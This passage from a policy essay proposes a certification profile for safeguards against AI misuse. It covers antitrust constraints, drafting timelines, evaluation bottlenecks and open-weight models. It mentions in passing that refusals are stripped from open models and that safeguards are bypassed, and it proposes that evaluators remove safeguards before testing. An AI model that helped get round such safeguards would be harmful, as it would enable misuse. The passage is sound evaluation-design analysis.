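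- Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports a bipartisan Senate bill from July that would exempt AI companies when they share threat information. That would help with a restricted list of attacks more than with the profile itself.
- The two agencies are also revising their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which date from 2000, according to U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

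Private plaintiffs can sue regardless of what the antitrust agencies say, although Mondaq notes that courts may find agency guidance persuasive. But Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than one might assume from the debate over a waiver, and that seems right for a threat list.

The design of the profile can lower the risk further. Governments can write the first list, any developer can join, and members can avoid discussing prices, release plans and unreleased capabilities. Setting a minimum rather than requiring exact conformance probably helps too, because competitors can still try to be safer than the minimum. An agreement that nobody may certify against more than two threats would remove a reason to do so.

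### Drafting more slowly than models appear

A collaborative profile usually takes two to five years to develop, but a leading model may be obsolete within one. Mirko Malacario of Italy's cybersecurity agency raised the broader issue in Rome, and ICCC's *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026) asks whether it still makes sense to certify products the same way as before.

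The delay is a serious problem for the tests but less so for the threats, which barely changed in eleven years of the network device profile. A misuse profile could update its list of threats every two years and put the tests in a separate document. Costafreda-Fu and colleagues suggest updating their security standard twice a year, which would also be reasonable for the tests. The EU's drafters needed about nine months for the whole Code, so a first version of the profile within a year is realistic if somebody has the authority to end the discussion.

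The evaluation itself may be the worse bottleneck. The 20 projects under T.SPLIT take a month, and recruiting 400 novices could take longer. A laboratory could run T.BYPASS and T.ACT on every release and repeat the slow tests only when a short screening exam shows a clear jump in ability. The laboratory would have to set and mark the exam, because a developer in a hurry has an incentive to find that nothing has changed.

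It would also help if every assumption expired after two years unless the members voted to renew it. This would keep a condition that made sense for one generation of models from surviving by default, the way assumptions from 1985 survived in the Windows 2000 profile.

### Developers who stay outside

Some developers will not take part, and those that publish their models' weights can't meet the profile as written. A.WEIGHTS is false for their products as soon as they are released, T.SPLIT and T.APPROVED are meaningless without accounts to monitor, and within hours people may remove any refusals the model learned.

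The profile could include a separate module for open models. The laboratory would first remove the safeguards, as an attacker would, and then test the model against T.INSTRUCT and T.ACT. An open model would pass only if it lacked the ability to do serious harm. This is much stricter than the rule for a hosted model, and companies that publish weights would call it unfair. But the rule follows from their choice to publish the weights, and a looser one would certify safeguards that users can remove. Hugging Face's complaint about the EU Code, that such rules shut out small firms, would be harder to answer, though public funding for the tests would partly address it.

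Companies that could comply but refuse need an incentive. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) explains that the American national scheme accepts a product for evaluation only if it claims conformance to an approved profile. A vendor that wants an American certificate therefore can't just use a target it wrote itself. Few AI buyers ask for certificates, so the pressure would have to come mostly from law, as it does in the EU for companies that have not signed its Code. Buyers and laws both have little influence over a developer that sells nothing to Western governments and has no business in Europe.

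The profile would still be of some use if some developers didn't adopt it. Attackers can compare models and pick the least protected, so regulators need to know how weak its protections are. The test for T.INSTRUCT compares a model with a baseline of internet access without AI, so a poorly protected model on the market doesn't make it easier for others to pass. A laboratory could also download an open model, run the same tests without the developer's consent and publish the results.
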